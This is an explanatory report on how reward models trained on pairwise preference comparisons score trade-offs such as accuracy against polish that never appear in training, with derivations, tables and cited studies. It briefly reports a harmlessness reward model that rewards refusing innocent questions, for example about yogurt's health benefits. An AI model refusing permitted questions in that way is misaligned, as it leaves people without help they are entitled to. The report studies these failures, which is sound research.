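# How reward models score trade-offs absent from their training comparisons

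## Preference comparisons, reward models and what is done with their scores

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each response from a language model a single score, meant to reflect how good people would judge the response to be. Developers train it on comparisons, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person or another AI system preferred. They then use the scores in place of human judgement, either to pick the best of several responses or to train the language model further. This process is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the original ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training chat assistants. Some authors call reward models "preference models".

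Responses differ in many attributes, such as accuracy, polish, length and helpfulness. Suppose that in every training comparison an accurate, polished answer beat an inaccurate, clumsy one. After training, a developer gives the reward model an accurate but clumsy answer and a polished but inaccurate one. The model outputs a score for any text, so it will score both, and one score will almost certainly be higher. But no training comparison set accuracy against polish, so the labels provide no evidence about which answer people would choose.

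### From comparisons to scores

Developers collect comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good answer or give one a calibrated score. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture for a course on RLHF, Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude that forces the annotator to lean one way. Almost everyone then discards the strength of the preference and keeps only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". These labels also leave out the reason for the choice, so they are the same whether an annotator may have preferred an answer for its facts, its tone or its length.

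To turn such labels into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

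Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. People choose A 50% of the time when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into one number. Training adjusts it to minimise the average, over all comparisons, of

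$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big)$$

The loss on a pair is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response one unit above the rejected one, and 1.31 when the chosen response scores one unit below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its predictions. Neither does adding a different constant for each prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. A raw score of 3 therefore means nothing on its own. This is mostly harmless, since the usual procedures compare responses to one prompt at a time, but it matters if a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest scores overall. The plain true answer and the polished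 false one respond to the same prompt, so these constants don't affect the gap between their scores, which is what the usual procedures use.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the loss splits into two parts. One is a constant that training cannot change. The other is the average mismatch between the true preference probability and the model's prediction, weighted by how often each kind of pair occurs in the data, so a kind of pair that never occurs has weight zero. Their guarantee that training recovers the true preferences likewise applies only to the pairs that annotators compare.

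The guarantee also requires that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and real choices may not. When they don't, training settles on the closest preferences that the formula can express. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues found that predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the simulated choices followed the formula, and 6.6 points when the researchers deliberately made them violate it.

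### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of the scores is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the language model. Rejection sampling is similar, but it trains the language model on the highest-scoring responses. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that successful implementations of rejection sampling have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

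Reinforcement learning changes the language model directly. In this setting people call the model under training the policy, and the model from which training starts the reference policy. The training seeks a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another, and weighted by $\beta$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. But staying close to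 the reference policy does not ensure that the reward model can correctly rank a plain true answer against a polished false one, because both may be ordinary outputs of that policy.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. For two responses to the same prompt, the odds of one over the other therefore change by a factor of $\exp(\text{score gap}/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of one unit multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so a small error in the gap can change the odds greatly.

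Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. They ran the exact solution backwards: if each reward function has a best policy, then each policy is the best one for some reward function. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, that reward is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

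so a response has a high implicit reward if the policy has become more likely to produce it than the reference policy was. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, and the prompt-only term cancels, leaving a loss that a developer can minimise by training the policy on the comparisons themselves. According to Lambert, DPO and its variants come out slightly behind reinforcement learning in controlled studies but remain in wide use because they are so much simpler. For the plain true answer and the polished false one, the change of method brings no new evidence. DPO extracts its implicit reward from the same labels, and if the labels leave a gap open for a reward model they leave it open for DPO.

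### Wrong labels, too few labels, missing comparisons

A reward model that prefers the polished false answer may do so for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ.

The labels may be wrong because annotators chose the smoother text without checking the facts, or because the wording of the instructions led them to prefer it. Collecting more labels from the same annotators only reinforces the mistake in the model, so the developer needs better judges or better instructions.

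The labels may also be right but too few, so that chance patterns in a small sample distort the scores. More data of the same kind helps in this case. In the simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, where true scores lay between −1 and 1, the typical error in the learned scores fell from 0.24 with 128 comparisons to 0.10 with 131,072.

The rest of this subject concerns data with no trade-off comparisons, which are pairs where one response is better on one attribute and worse on another. In this case every label is correct, and there may be millions of them, but more data from the same source will also lack these comparisons.

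The mathematics keeps scarcity and missing comparisons apart. Pukdee and colleagues derived an upper bound on the error of the learned score gaps, and in simplified form it is a product:

$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\text{connectivity}} \times \left(\text{complexity of the model class} + \frac{\text{constant}}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

The number of comparisons, n, affects the bracket, while connectivity depends on which pairs the data contain. Connectivity measures how much two candidate scoring functions that disagree about the responses of interest also disagree about the training pairs, in the worst case over all such candidates. If two functions agree on every training pair but disagree about the plain true answer and the polished false one, connectivity is zero and the bound gives no guarantee, however large n is.

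Four public preference datasets provide some evidence that this matters outside simulations. Pukdee and colleagues trained a simple reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each dataset, then tested all four models on comparisons from one of them, UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instruction-following tasks. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself did best, at 82.2%. The SHP model reached 78.4% and the HH-RLHF model 74.0%, even though the HH-RLHF model separated the responses by wider margins. SHP had more than four times as much connectivity to the test pairs as HH-RLHF. Scarcity alone does not explain the ranking, because each model had the same number of labels. However, the results give only weak support for any single explanation, because there were only four datasets, they differ in many other ways, and another reward model supplied the test labels.

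Bad labels, too little data and missing comparisons can look the same in a reward model's scores. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a harmlessness reward model that gives high scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. Any of the three problems could have produced those scores.

Current practice can come close to leaving trade-offs out of the training comparisons. Lambert reports that the developers of two open models of 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, built preference pairs by taking the chosen response from a language model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. One would expect the larger model to win on both facts and prose. The contrast is deliberate, as *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a large difference between chosen and rejected responses was critical for gains from DPO. In a fifth of the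 Olmo 3 pairs, the chosen response was also longer by more than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). These pairs surely include some trade-offs, since small models are sometimes right and large ones sometimes wrong, but the method is not designed to produce them.

### Why held-out accuracy does not reveal the hole

Developers usually check a reward model by setting some comparisons aside and counting how often the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the standard definition, which counts an exact tie as half a success. The check detects overfitting well. But if the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, accuracy and polish rise and fall together in both sets. A model that rewards only polish will then pick the same winners as a model that rewards only accuracy, and both will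 get the same test result.

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) tested how correlation between two qualities in the training data affects a reward model. They took responses from UltraFeedback, each graded from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the true reward as one quarter of the first grade plus three quarters of the second. They also used this rule to produce the labels, so wrong labels could not explain any errors the models made. They then built training sets in which the correlation between the two grades ranged from 0 to 0.9, and tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation as in training and on pairs in which the two grades tended to move in opposite directions.

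| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same-source test | Accuracy, opposed test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The same-source column falls by under two points and the opposed column by almost seven, so a developer who had only the same-source column would conclude that little had changed. The gap between the columns is about ten points at a correlation of 0.9, but the correlation explains only part of it. The gap is already nearly five points at zero correlation, perhaps because opposed grades partly cancel and leave pairs that are harder to rank. The correlation across the whole of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is roughly the usual case.

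Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute this result to a shortage of data, because even at a correlation of 0.9 some training pairs broke the pattern, and enough of them would in principle have settled the question. They also regard perfect correlation as unrealistic, which is fair, so having no comparisons that pose a trade-off is the extreme case of having few. If one pair in a thousand poses the trade-off, 10,000 labels include about ten that bear on it. A test set from the same source has the same proportions, so the model's ranking of those pairs barely affects its average score.

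Other results also suggest that held-out accuracy measures too little. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), which presents the POLAR family of reward models, reports that the versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted human preferences about equally well, yet the larger one gave clearly better results in reinforcement learning. Missing comparisons are only one possible cause of that difference. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee a well-behaved policy.

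### An example in numbers

A small artificial case makes it possible to follow the problem exactly. Responses have two attributes, accuracy and polish, each measured in units. The true reward is

$$r = 1.25 \times \text{accuracy} - 0.25 \times \text{polish}$$

People in this example care a lot about accuracy and mildly dislike polish. In every training comparison, the two attributes differ by the same amount, so a response that is one unit more accurate is also one unit more polished. The difference vector of a comparison is one response's attributes minus the other's, which here gives (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on. Annotators choose exactly according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and the number of comparisons is unlimited, so wrong labels and scarce data are not factors.

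| Comparison | Accuracy difference | Polish difference | True reward gap | People who prefer the more accurate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pair, small contrast | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Training pair, large contrast | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Plain true answer against polished false one | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 82% |

In the training pairs, the more polished response usually wins, although polish lowers the true reward. The last row shows the trade-off comparison, and no pair like it occurs in training. Its correct gap is 1.5 in favour of the true answer. A reward model that fits the first two rows perfectly will also produce a number for the last row.

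## What a set of comparisons determines and what it leaves open

Suppose the reward model in the example is linear, so that it scores a response as

$$\hat r = w_a \times \text{accuracy} + w_p \times \text{polish}$$

and training only has to find two weights. When one response is a unit ahead on both attributes, the predicted gap is $w_a + w_p$, and when it is two units ahead, the predicted gap is twice that. The labels fix these gaps at 1 and 2, but both lead to the same equation, $w_a + w_p = 1$. One equation in two unknowns has infinitely many solutions, and each of them fits every training comparison perfectly.

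For the plain true answer against the polished false one, the predicted gap is $w_a - w_p$, and here the solutions disagree:

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on polish | Gap in a training pair, (1, 1) | Gap in favour of the plain true answer | People predicted to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 5 | 99% |
| 1.25 (true) | −0.25 (true) | 1 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
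| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 27% |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 5% |

Substituting $w_p = 1 - w_a$ turns the gap into $2w_a - 1$, which can take any value. More pairs of the same kind only repeat the equation the developer already has.

The same reasoning works for any number of attributes. If $w$ is the list of weights and $d$ is a difference vector, the gap is $w \cdot d$, the sum of each weight times the matching difference. The training comparisons determine the gap for a new pair with difference vector $q$ exactly when $q$ is a sum of multiples of the training difference vectors. If it is, the new gap is the same sum of multiples of the training gaps, which the labels have already fixed. If it isn't, some change to the weights alters the gap for $q$ without altering any training gap. In the example, moving any amount of weight from polish to accuracy is such a change. The comparisons therefore fix the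 gap only for multiples of (1, 1), such as (3, 3) or (0.5, 0.5), and leave it open for every other difference, including (1, 0), which is one more unit of accuracy at equal polish.

The problem is harder to spot with more than two attributes. Suppose an answer's length is the amount of fact in it plus the amount of explanation, and that these two amounts vary independently and equally. Each then correlates with length at only about 0.71, so a developer who checks attributes two at a time will not see that the two together determine length exactly. Raising the weights on fact and explanation by one and lowering the weight on length by one changes no prediction. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether people prefer longer answers or the facts and explanation that make them longer.

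An attribute also has to vary within pairs. If every response to a legal question is formal and every response to a casual question is informal, tone varies across the dataset but not in the difference vectors. The same limit appears in genetics. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer et al., 2025) models what happens to cells when researchers switch genes off. If one gene is off in every experiment, nobody can separate its effect from the cell's baseline state.

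Comparisons can determine a gap that nobody has tested directly. If people compare A with B and B with C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) covers the case where each response has its own free score. In that case, the comparisons determine every gap if they link all the responses into one network. In the running example, no chain of comparisons links the plain true answer to the polished false one. Accuracy and polish rise or fall together by the same amount in each comparison, and the plain true answer is one unit higher on accuracy than on polish, so every response that a chain can reach from it is too. The polished false answer is one unit lower on accuracy than on polish.

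### How well the data cover a direction

So far a gap has been either determined or not. Real datasets are less clear-cut, and the second-moment matrix $\Sigma$ gives a measure of degree. It is the average, over all $n$ comparisons, of each difference vector multiplied by itself as an outer product:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^\top, \qquad v^\top \Sigma\, v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v \cdot d_i)^2$$

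The second formula shows what the matrix is for. If the learned weights differ from the true ones by $v$, then $v^\top \Sigma v$ is the average squared error of the predicted gaps on the training pairs. Take a dataset with equal numbers of (1, 1) and (2, 2) pairs:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2.5 \\ 2.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

An error of (1, 1) in the weights gives an average squared error of 10 in the predicted gaps, which training would quickly correct. An error of (1, −1) gives zero. The vectors that give zero make up the null space of $\Sigma$, which here consists of all multiples of (1, −1).

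Zhu and colleagues proved a guarantee for learned weights in these terms. With $k$ attributes, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error $e = \hat w - w$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{e^\top \Sigma\, e} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{k + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The constant $C$ grows with the size of the possible rewards, because a label that almost always comes out the same way carries little information about the size of the gap. The right-hand side shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but the left-hand side is a semi-norm, a measure of size that can be zero for a nonzero vector. In the example, an error of (1000, −1000) satisfies the guarantee just as an error of (0.1, −0.1) does.

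To find out how far the guarantee reaches, one can compute the coverage norm of a new difference vector $q$, which uses the inverse of $\Sigma$:

$$\|q\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{q^\top \Sigma^{-1} q}, \qquad |e \cdot q| \;\le\; \sqrt{e^\top \Sigma\, e}\;\times\; \|q\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$$

Like the bound by Pukdee and colleagues, the inequality (an instance of Cauchy-Schwarz) separates the amount of data from the kinds of pairs in it, but with the coverage norm in place of 1/connectivity. A large coverage norm means that $q$ points in a direction in which the training pairs hardly vary.

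When $\Sigma$ has a null space it has no inverse, so the usual practice is to add a small number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry before inverting. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the coverage norm in the example is 0.63 for (1, 1) and 14 for (1, −1). With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the norm for (1, 1) is still 0.63, but the norm for (1, −1) rises to 141. The norm for (1, −1) grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero, which indicates that the comparisons leave that direction undetermined.

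Zhu and colleagues apply the norm to policies, using the average attributes of the best policy's responses minus a fixed reference vector. Their paper shows why the subtraction matters with an example in which one response has attributes (1, 1) and the other (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so the data never vary the first attribute. Without a reference vector, the norm of the first response grows without bound, even though the data cover the difference between the two responses well. With the second response as the reference, the norm is at most 1. Like the scores, the norm is meaningful only for differences. It can also be used to choose the next comparison to collect, by picking the one with the largest norm.

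A real reward model has many more than two attributes. Zhu and colleagues treat these as the internal features of a pre-trained language model just before its last layer, and they hold those features fixed. They acknowledge that InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, kept training the features while learning the reward. A model with thousands of features will have many directions in which the responses in 10,000 comparisons barely differ. Most of these directions do no harm, because no two plausible responses differ along them. An undetermined direction matters when a language model can write two responses that differ along it. For example, a model can easily write both a plain true answer and a polished false one.

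### Attributes that vary separately but never conflict

In a second kind of training pair, one response is a unit more accurate and both are equally polished, so the difference vector is (1, 0). Together, (1, 0) and (1, 1) span both dimensions, so the comparisons now determine every gap, even though none of them sets accuracy against polish. People choose the more accurate response 78% of the time when polish is equal and 73% of the time when it is also more polished. Applying the inverse of the logistic function, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, to these rates gives gaps of about 1.25 and 1. The weight on accuracy is therefore 1.25, the weight on polish is −0.25, and the gap for the trade-off comparison is 1.5.

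This works only because people disagree with one another, or with themselves. If everyone always chose the response with the higher reward, both rates would be 100%, and the labels would show only that $w_a > 0$ and $w_a + w_p > 0$. Weights of 1 on accuracy and 3 on polish satisfy both conditions, yet they put the polished false answer ahead by 2. Adding pairs that differ only in polish would show that the polish weight is negative, since people would always pick the less polished response. In this example, that is enough to settle the winner, but it doesn't determine the size of the weight.

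When people like both attributes, noiseless comparisons without trade-offs don't determine even which response wins a trade-off. For example, weights of (5, 1) and (1, 5) give the same noiseless labels on every pair in which one response is at least as good on both attributes, but opposite labels when each response is better on one attribute by the same amount. Labels are noiseless when a fixed rule computes them from the attributes, and nearly noiseless when they come from a majority vote over many annotators. A developer who removes disagreement in these ways may be discarding the only evidence about the ratio between the weights.

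Inferring weights from choice rates also requires the formula to be right. Suppose that people do not care about polish, but find a pair harder to judge when the responses differ in two ways, and guess on one in six such pairs. The rate then falls from 78% to 73%. The labels are the same as before, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them still gives polish a negative weight. Treating the reward as linear is an even stronger assumption.

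The indirect route also takes more labels. By a rough calculation, it takes about 50 labels of each kind to put the inferred trade-off gap two standard errors above zero, while direct trade-off comparisons would take about a dozen. Direct comparisons would also identify the winner without any assumption about how accuracy and polish combine.

### Attributes that usually move together

Most datasets contain some trade-off comparisons, just not many. Suppose that the differences in accuracy and in polish have equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$. The squared coverage norm is then proportional to $1/(1+\rho)$ for (1, 1) and to $1/(1-\rho)$ for (1, −1). The amount of data needed for a given precision is proportional to the squared norm, so learning the contrast between the two weights takes about

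$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

times as many comparisons as learning their sum. A special case makes the formula easier to grasp. If every pair differs by exactly one unit on each attribute, a pair is either (1, 1) or (1, −1). Ordinary pairs carry information only about the sum and trade-off pairs only about the contrast, and the ratio is just the number of ordinary pairs for each trade-off pair.

| Correlation of the differences | Share of trade-off pairs in the special case | Data needed for the contrast, relative to the sum |
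|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 199 |
| 0.999 | 0.05% | 1,999 |

These figures treat every label as equally informative, which is roughly true when the gaps are moderate.

A simple model trained on a large dataset can still learn which side of a trade-off to prefer when the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.99, a set of 10,000 comparisons has about 50 trade-off pairs, which estimate the true gap of 1.5 with a standard error of about 0.4. That is imprecise but good enough to pick the winner. At 0.999, there are only five trade-off pairs and the standard error is about 1.2, so the model could pick either side.

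Training a reward model is harder than this for two reasons. First, the simple model is given the two attributes, whereas a reward model has to infer accuracy and polish from text, with few examples in which the more accurate answer is not also the more polished one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured a sharp drop on opposed pairs at a correlation of only 0.9, which fits this explanation. Second, a handful of labelling mistakes can decide the result. Suppose that annotators overlook the false claim in 25 of the 50 trade-off pairs and choose the polished answer each time. The share who favour the true answer falls from 82% to 41%, and the estimated gap changes sign. Those 25 pairs are 0.25% of the dataset, too few to show up in any overall measure of label quality.

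### The conditions for a causal answer

Whether people would choose a plain true answer over a polished false one if shown both is a question about an intervention, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat it with the tools statisticians use for medical trials. The prompt and its two responses are the treatment, and the label is the outcome. Each person has a potential label for every pair they could have seen, but the dataset contains only the labels for pairs they did see. The researchers list conditions under which the recorded labels determine the missing ones.

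Consistency requires the recorded label to match the label the person would give to that exact pair. It fails if, for example, the labelling software cut off the end of a response.

Unconfoundedness requires that no hidden factor influence both which pairs people see and what they prefer. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, doctors using a chatbot ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do. Labels on jargon-heavy answers then mostly reflect doctors' taste, and a model trained on them will misjudge what a layperson wants. If the developer knows which users are doctors, the model can account for this, but doctors and laypeople must then each see the full range of pairs.

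A further condition, positivity, normally requires every possible pair to have some chance of appearing in the data. Text data cannot realistically meet it because almost every response is unique. The researchers replace it with two conditions on attributes. Latent sufficiency means that the reward depends on the text only through a set of attributes. Latent positivity means that, for every kind of prompt, any combination of those attributes in one response has some chance of appearing alongside any combination in the other. If all these conditions hold, the expected label for a new pair equals the average label on observed pairs with the same attributes, even if the wording differs.

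Latent sufficiency is hard to satisfy because a developer rarely knows all the attributes. In the running example, if accuracy is left out, a model whose only input is polish fits the training pairs perfectly with a weight of 1 on polish, even though people mildly dislike polish.

The running example violates latent positivity. If each attribute is treated as yes or no, a response is either plain or polished and either true or false. That gives four kinds of response, and six kinds of pair in which the two responses have different attributes. The training data contain only one of these, a polished true response against a plain false one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write that when two attributes correlate perfectly, their effects cannot be separated.

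They add that their conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and a count shows how much room that leaves. The more a developer is willing to assume about the reward, the fewer kinds of pair the data have to contain:

| What the developer assumes about the reward | Kinds of pair needed with two yes-or-no attributes | With ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how different kinds of pair relate | all 6 | 523,776 |
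| Each combination has one score, and choices follow Bradley-Terry | 3, linking all four combinations | 1,023 |
| The score is also a sum of separate contributions | 2, in different directions | 10 |

Nobody will collect half a million kinds of pair, so every reward model leans on some assumption from further down the table.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that data from several sources can also help. If accuracy and polish are also perfectly correlated in a second dataset, but each unit of accuracy comes with only half a unit of polish, the gap is 1.125 and people choose the better response about 75% of the time. This gives a second equation, $w_a + 0.5\,w_p = 1.125$, and the two equations together yield the true weights. Neither dataset contains any trade-off comparisons, and neither would suffice alone. The people who labelled the two datasets must have the same preferences, though,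 because otherwise the two equations would describe different weights.

If a prompt's topic adds a fixed amount to the reward of every response, that amount cancels when two responses to the prompt are compared. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that the prompt's effect is rarely so simple. For example, the ideal level of conciseness is higher for a summary than for a short story. A developer whose comparisons vary conciseness only in summaries therefore cannot infer its value in stories, even with a perfect estimate for summaries.

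### When unseen combinations follow from seen ones

The last row of the table assumes that the reward is additive, meaning that it is the sum of a separate contribution from each attribute. Then the scores of three of the four kinds of response determine the score of the fourth. If the plain false answer is set at 0, and comparisons put the plain true answer at 1.25 and the polished true answer at 1, then polish must contribute −0.25. The polished false answer must therefore score −0.25, although no annotator ever saw one.

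Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, worked out how far this kind of inference can go for image classifiers. In their running example, the training photographs show waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water, and the test adds waterbirds on land. If each combination is written as a list of ones and zeros, the missing one equals "landbird on land" minus "landbird on water" plus "waterbird on water". All the combinations that can be built this way, with multipliers that sum to one, form the discrete affine hull of the training data. The researchers proved that a model with one separate term per attribute extends correctly to the whole hull, and that no guarantee is possible beyond it. This report's running example has only polished true and plain false answers, and the hull of those two combinations contains nothing else, so additivity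 alone does not guarantee correct scores for polished false or plain true answers.

*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2023) gives a related result for attributes that vary by degree, where each attribute adds its own contribution and that contribution can be a curve of any shape. The paper studies models that predict a value directly, but the difference between two additive rewards is also additive. Such models can extrapolate to new combinations of attributes if two conditions hold. Each attribute taken alone must have roughly the same distribution in training and in use, and the covariance of the attributes must be well-conditioned, which means that no weighted combination of them varies far less than the others. The case of the plain true answer can easily meet the first condition, since plain answers and true answers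 may both be common in training. Perfect correlation between accuracy and polish violates the second. If the two always have the same value, adding any curve to accuracy's contribution and subtracting the same curve from polish's leaves every training score unchanged.

Dong and Ma call their assumptions stylized, and they note that even a two-layer neural network has no guarantee outside the range of its training data without further assumptions. A standard bound on the error on new data uses the ratio of each input's frequency in use to its frequency in training, which is infinite for a combination absent from training. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) sets out to prove much better bounds for predictors that are the sum of two parts. Additivity helps because it replaces a question about combinations with questions about single attributes.

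People's preferences may well not be additive. Polish might make a false answer more acceptable, because it at least reads well, or it might make the answer worse, because it misleads. Consider three rewards that agree about every answer except the polished false one:

| Response | Additive | Polish redeems a false answer | Polish makes a false answer worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
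| Plain true | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Polished true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Polished false | −0.25 | 2 | −2 |
| People who choose plain true over polished false | 82% | 32% | 96% |

In the last two columns the attributes interact, so the value of polish depends on whether the answer is true. Comparisons among the first three responses come out the same under all three rewards, however many labels the developer collects. An additive model fits these comparisons perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that the reward is additive. Testing for the interaction requires showing annotators a polished false answer, and a developer who does that no longer needs to assume additivity.

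Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, try to predict the effects of combined inputs from data in which only one input is active at a time, such as the responses of cells to single drugs. They note that additive models do this easily but cannot represent interactions, so they place the random noise inside a nonlinear function, together with the inputs. The noise takes the function's argument beyond the range that single drugs reach, and the function's shape there can be inferred from the full distribution of outcomes. They must also assume that the interaction part of the outcome always rises or always falls as the noise increases. The method resembles the use of choice rates to recover a ratio of weights, because in both cases randomness provides information that average outcomes lack. Preference labels provide less of this information, because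 each kind of pair yields a single choice rate, while a drug experiment yields a distribution of measurements.

The problem also remains with a better internal representation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that the effects of genes add up in some hidden space, and prove that a model can recover that space from sufficiently varied experiments. It can then predict any new experiment whose difference from the baseline is a combination of differences already seen. In one of their examples, the model recovers the space completely but still cannot predict the effect of a third gene, because every experiment involved only the other two. Similarly, a reward model could represent accuracy and polish perfectly, as two separate features, without the comparisons determining how much each is worth.

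One could instead assume that some attributes do not matter. In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reliable prediction outside the range of the training data is infeasible without additional structure, and they propose assuming that whatever has changed is irrelevant to the label. Someone who has only seen cows in pastures can recognise a cow on a beach because the background does not affect whether it is a cow. In the running example, a developer might assume that polish is irrelevant to the reward. That gives accuracy a weight of 1 and polish a weight of 0, which puts the true answer ahead by 1, although the correct gap is 1.5. Assuming that accuracy is irrelevant reverses the weights, which fits the same comparisons equally well but puts the false answer ahead. A person would reject the second assumption because they know what answers are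 for, but the labels do not contain that knowledge.

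## How training settles what the comparisons leave open

Training produces one set of weights, even when infinitely many sets fit the comparisons. Which set it produces depends on the starting point, the training algorithm and how strongly the model represents each attribute, and none of these is evidence about what people want.

We start both weights of the running example's linear reward model at zero. A real reward model works with internal features rather than neat units of accuracy and polish, so we assume that one unit of accuracy changes the accuracy feature by one and one unit of polish changes the polish feature by three. For a training pair with difference vector (1, 1), the features differ by (1, 3), and the predicted gap is $u_a + 3u_p$, where $u_a$ and $u_p$ are the weights on the accuracy and polish features.

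Gradient descent, the basic method for training such models, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If people choose the more accurate response with probability $p$, one step changes the weights by

$$\Delta u = \eta\,\big(p - \sigma(u_a + 3u_p)\big)\,(1, 3)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the bracketed term is the real choice rate minus the predicted rate. At the start the model predicts 50% and the real rate is 73%, so the first step is $0.23\,\eta\,(1, 3)$. The (2, 2) pairs contribute steps along (2, 6), which is the same direction. Every step is therefore a multiple of (1, 3), so the polish weight is always three times the accuracy weight.

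Training stops when the predicted gap reaches 1, at $u_a = 0.1$ and $u_p = 0.3$. Since a unit of polish changes its feature by three, the learned reward is 0.1 per unit of accuracy and 0.9 per unit of polish. The threefold difference in scale produces a ninefold difference in reward because scale affects both how fast the weights grow and how the model computes a score. For the plain true answer against the polished false one, the predicted gap is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The model therefore predicts that 31% of people would choose the true answer, but 82% actually would.

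Of all the weights that fit the comparisons, these have the smallest sum of squares, so they are called the minimum-norm solution. Any other solution adds a component at right angles to (1, 3), which makes the weights larger without changing any training prediction. Adding a small penalty on squared weights to the loss would give almost the same solution, so gradient descent from zero acts like a mild preference for small weights even without that penalty.

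If polish has $s$ times the scale of accuracy, the learned rewards are $1/(1+s^2)$ per unit of accuracy and $s^2/(1+s^2)$ per unit of polish:

| Scale of polish relative to accuracy | Reward per unit of accuracy | Reward per unit of polish | Gap in favour of the plain true answer | People predicted to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 65% |
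| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 31% |

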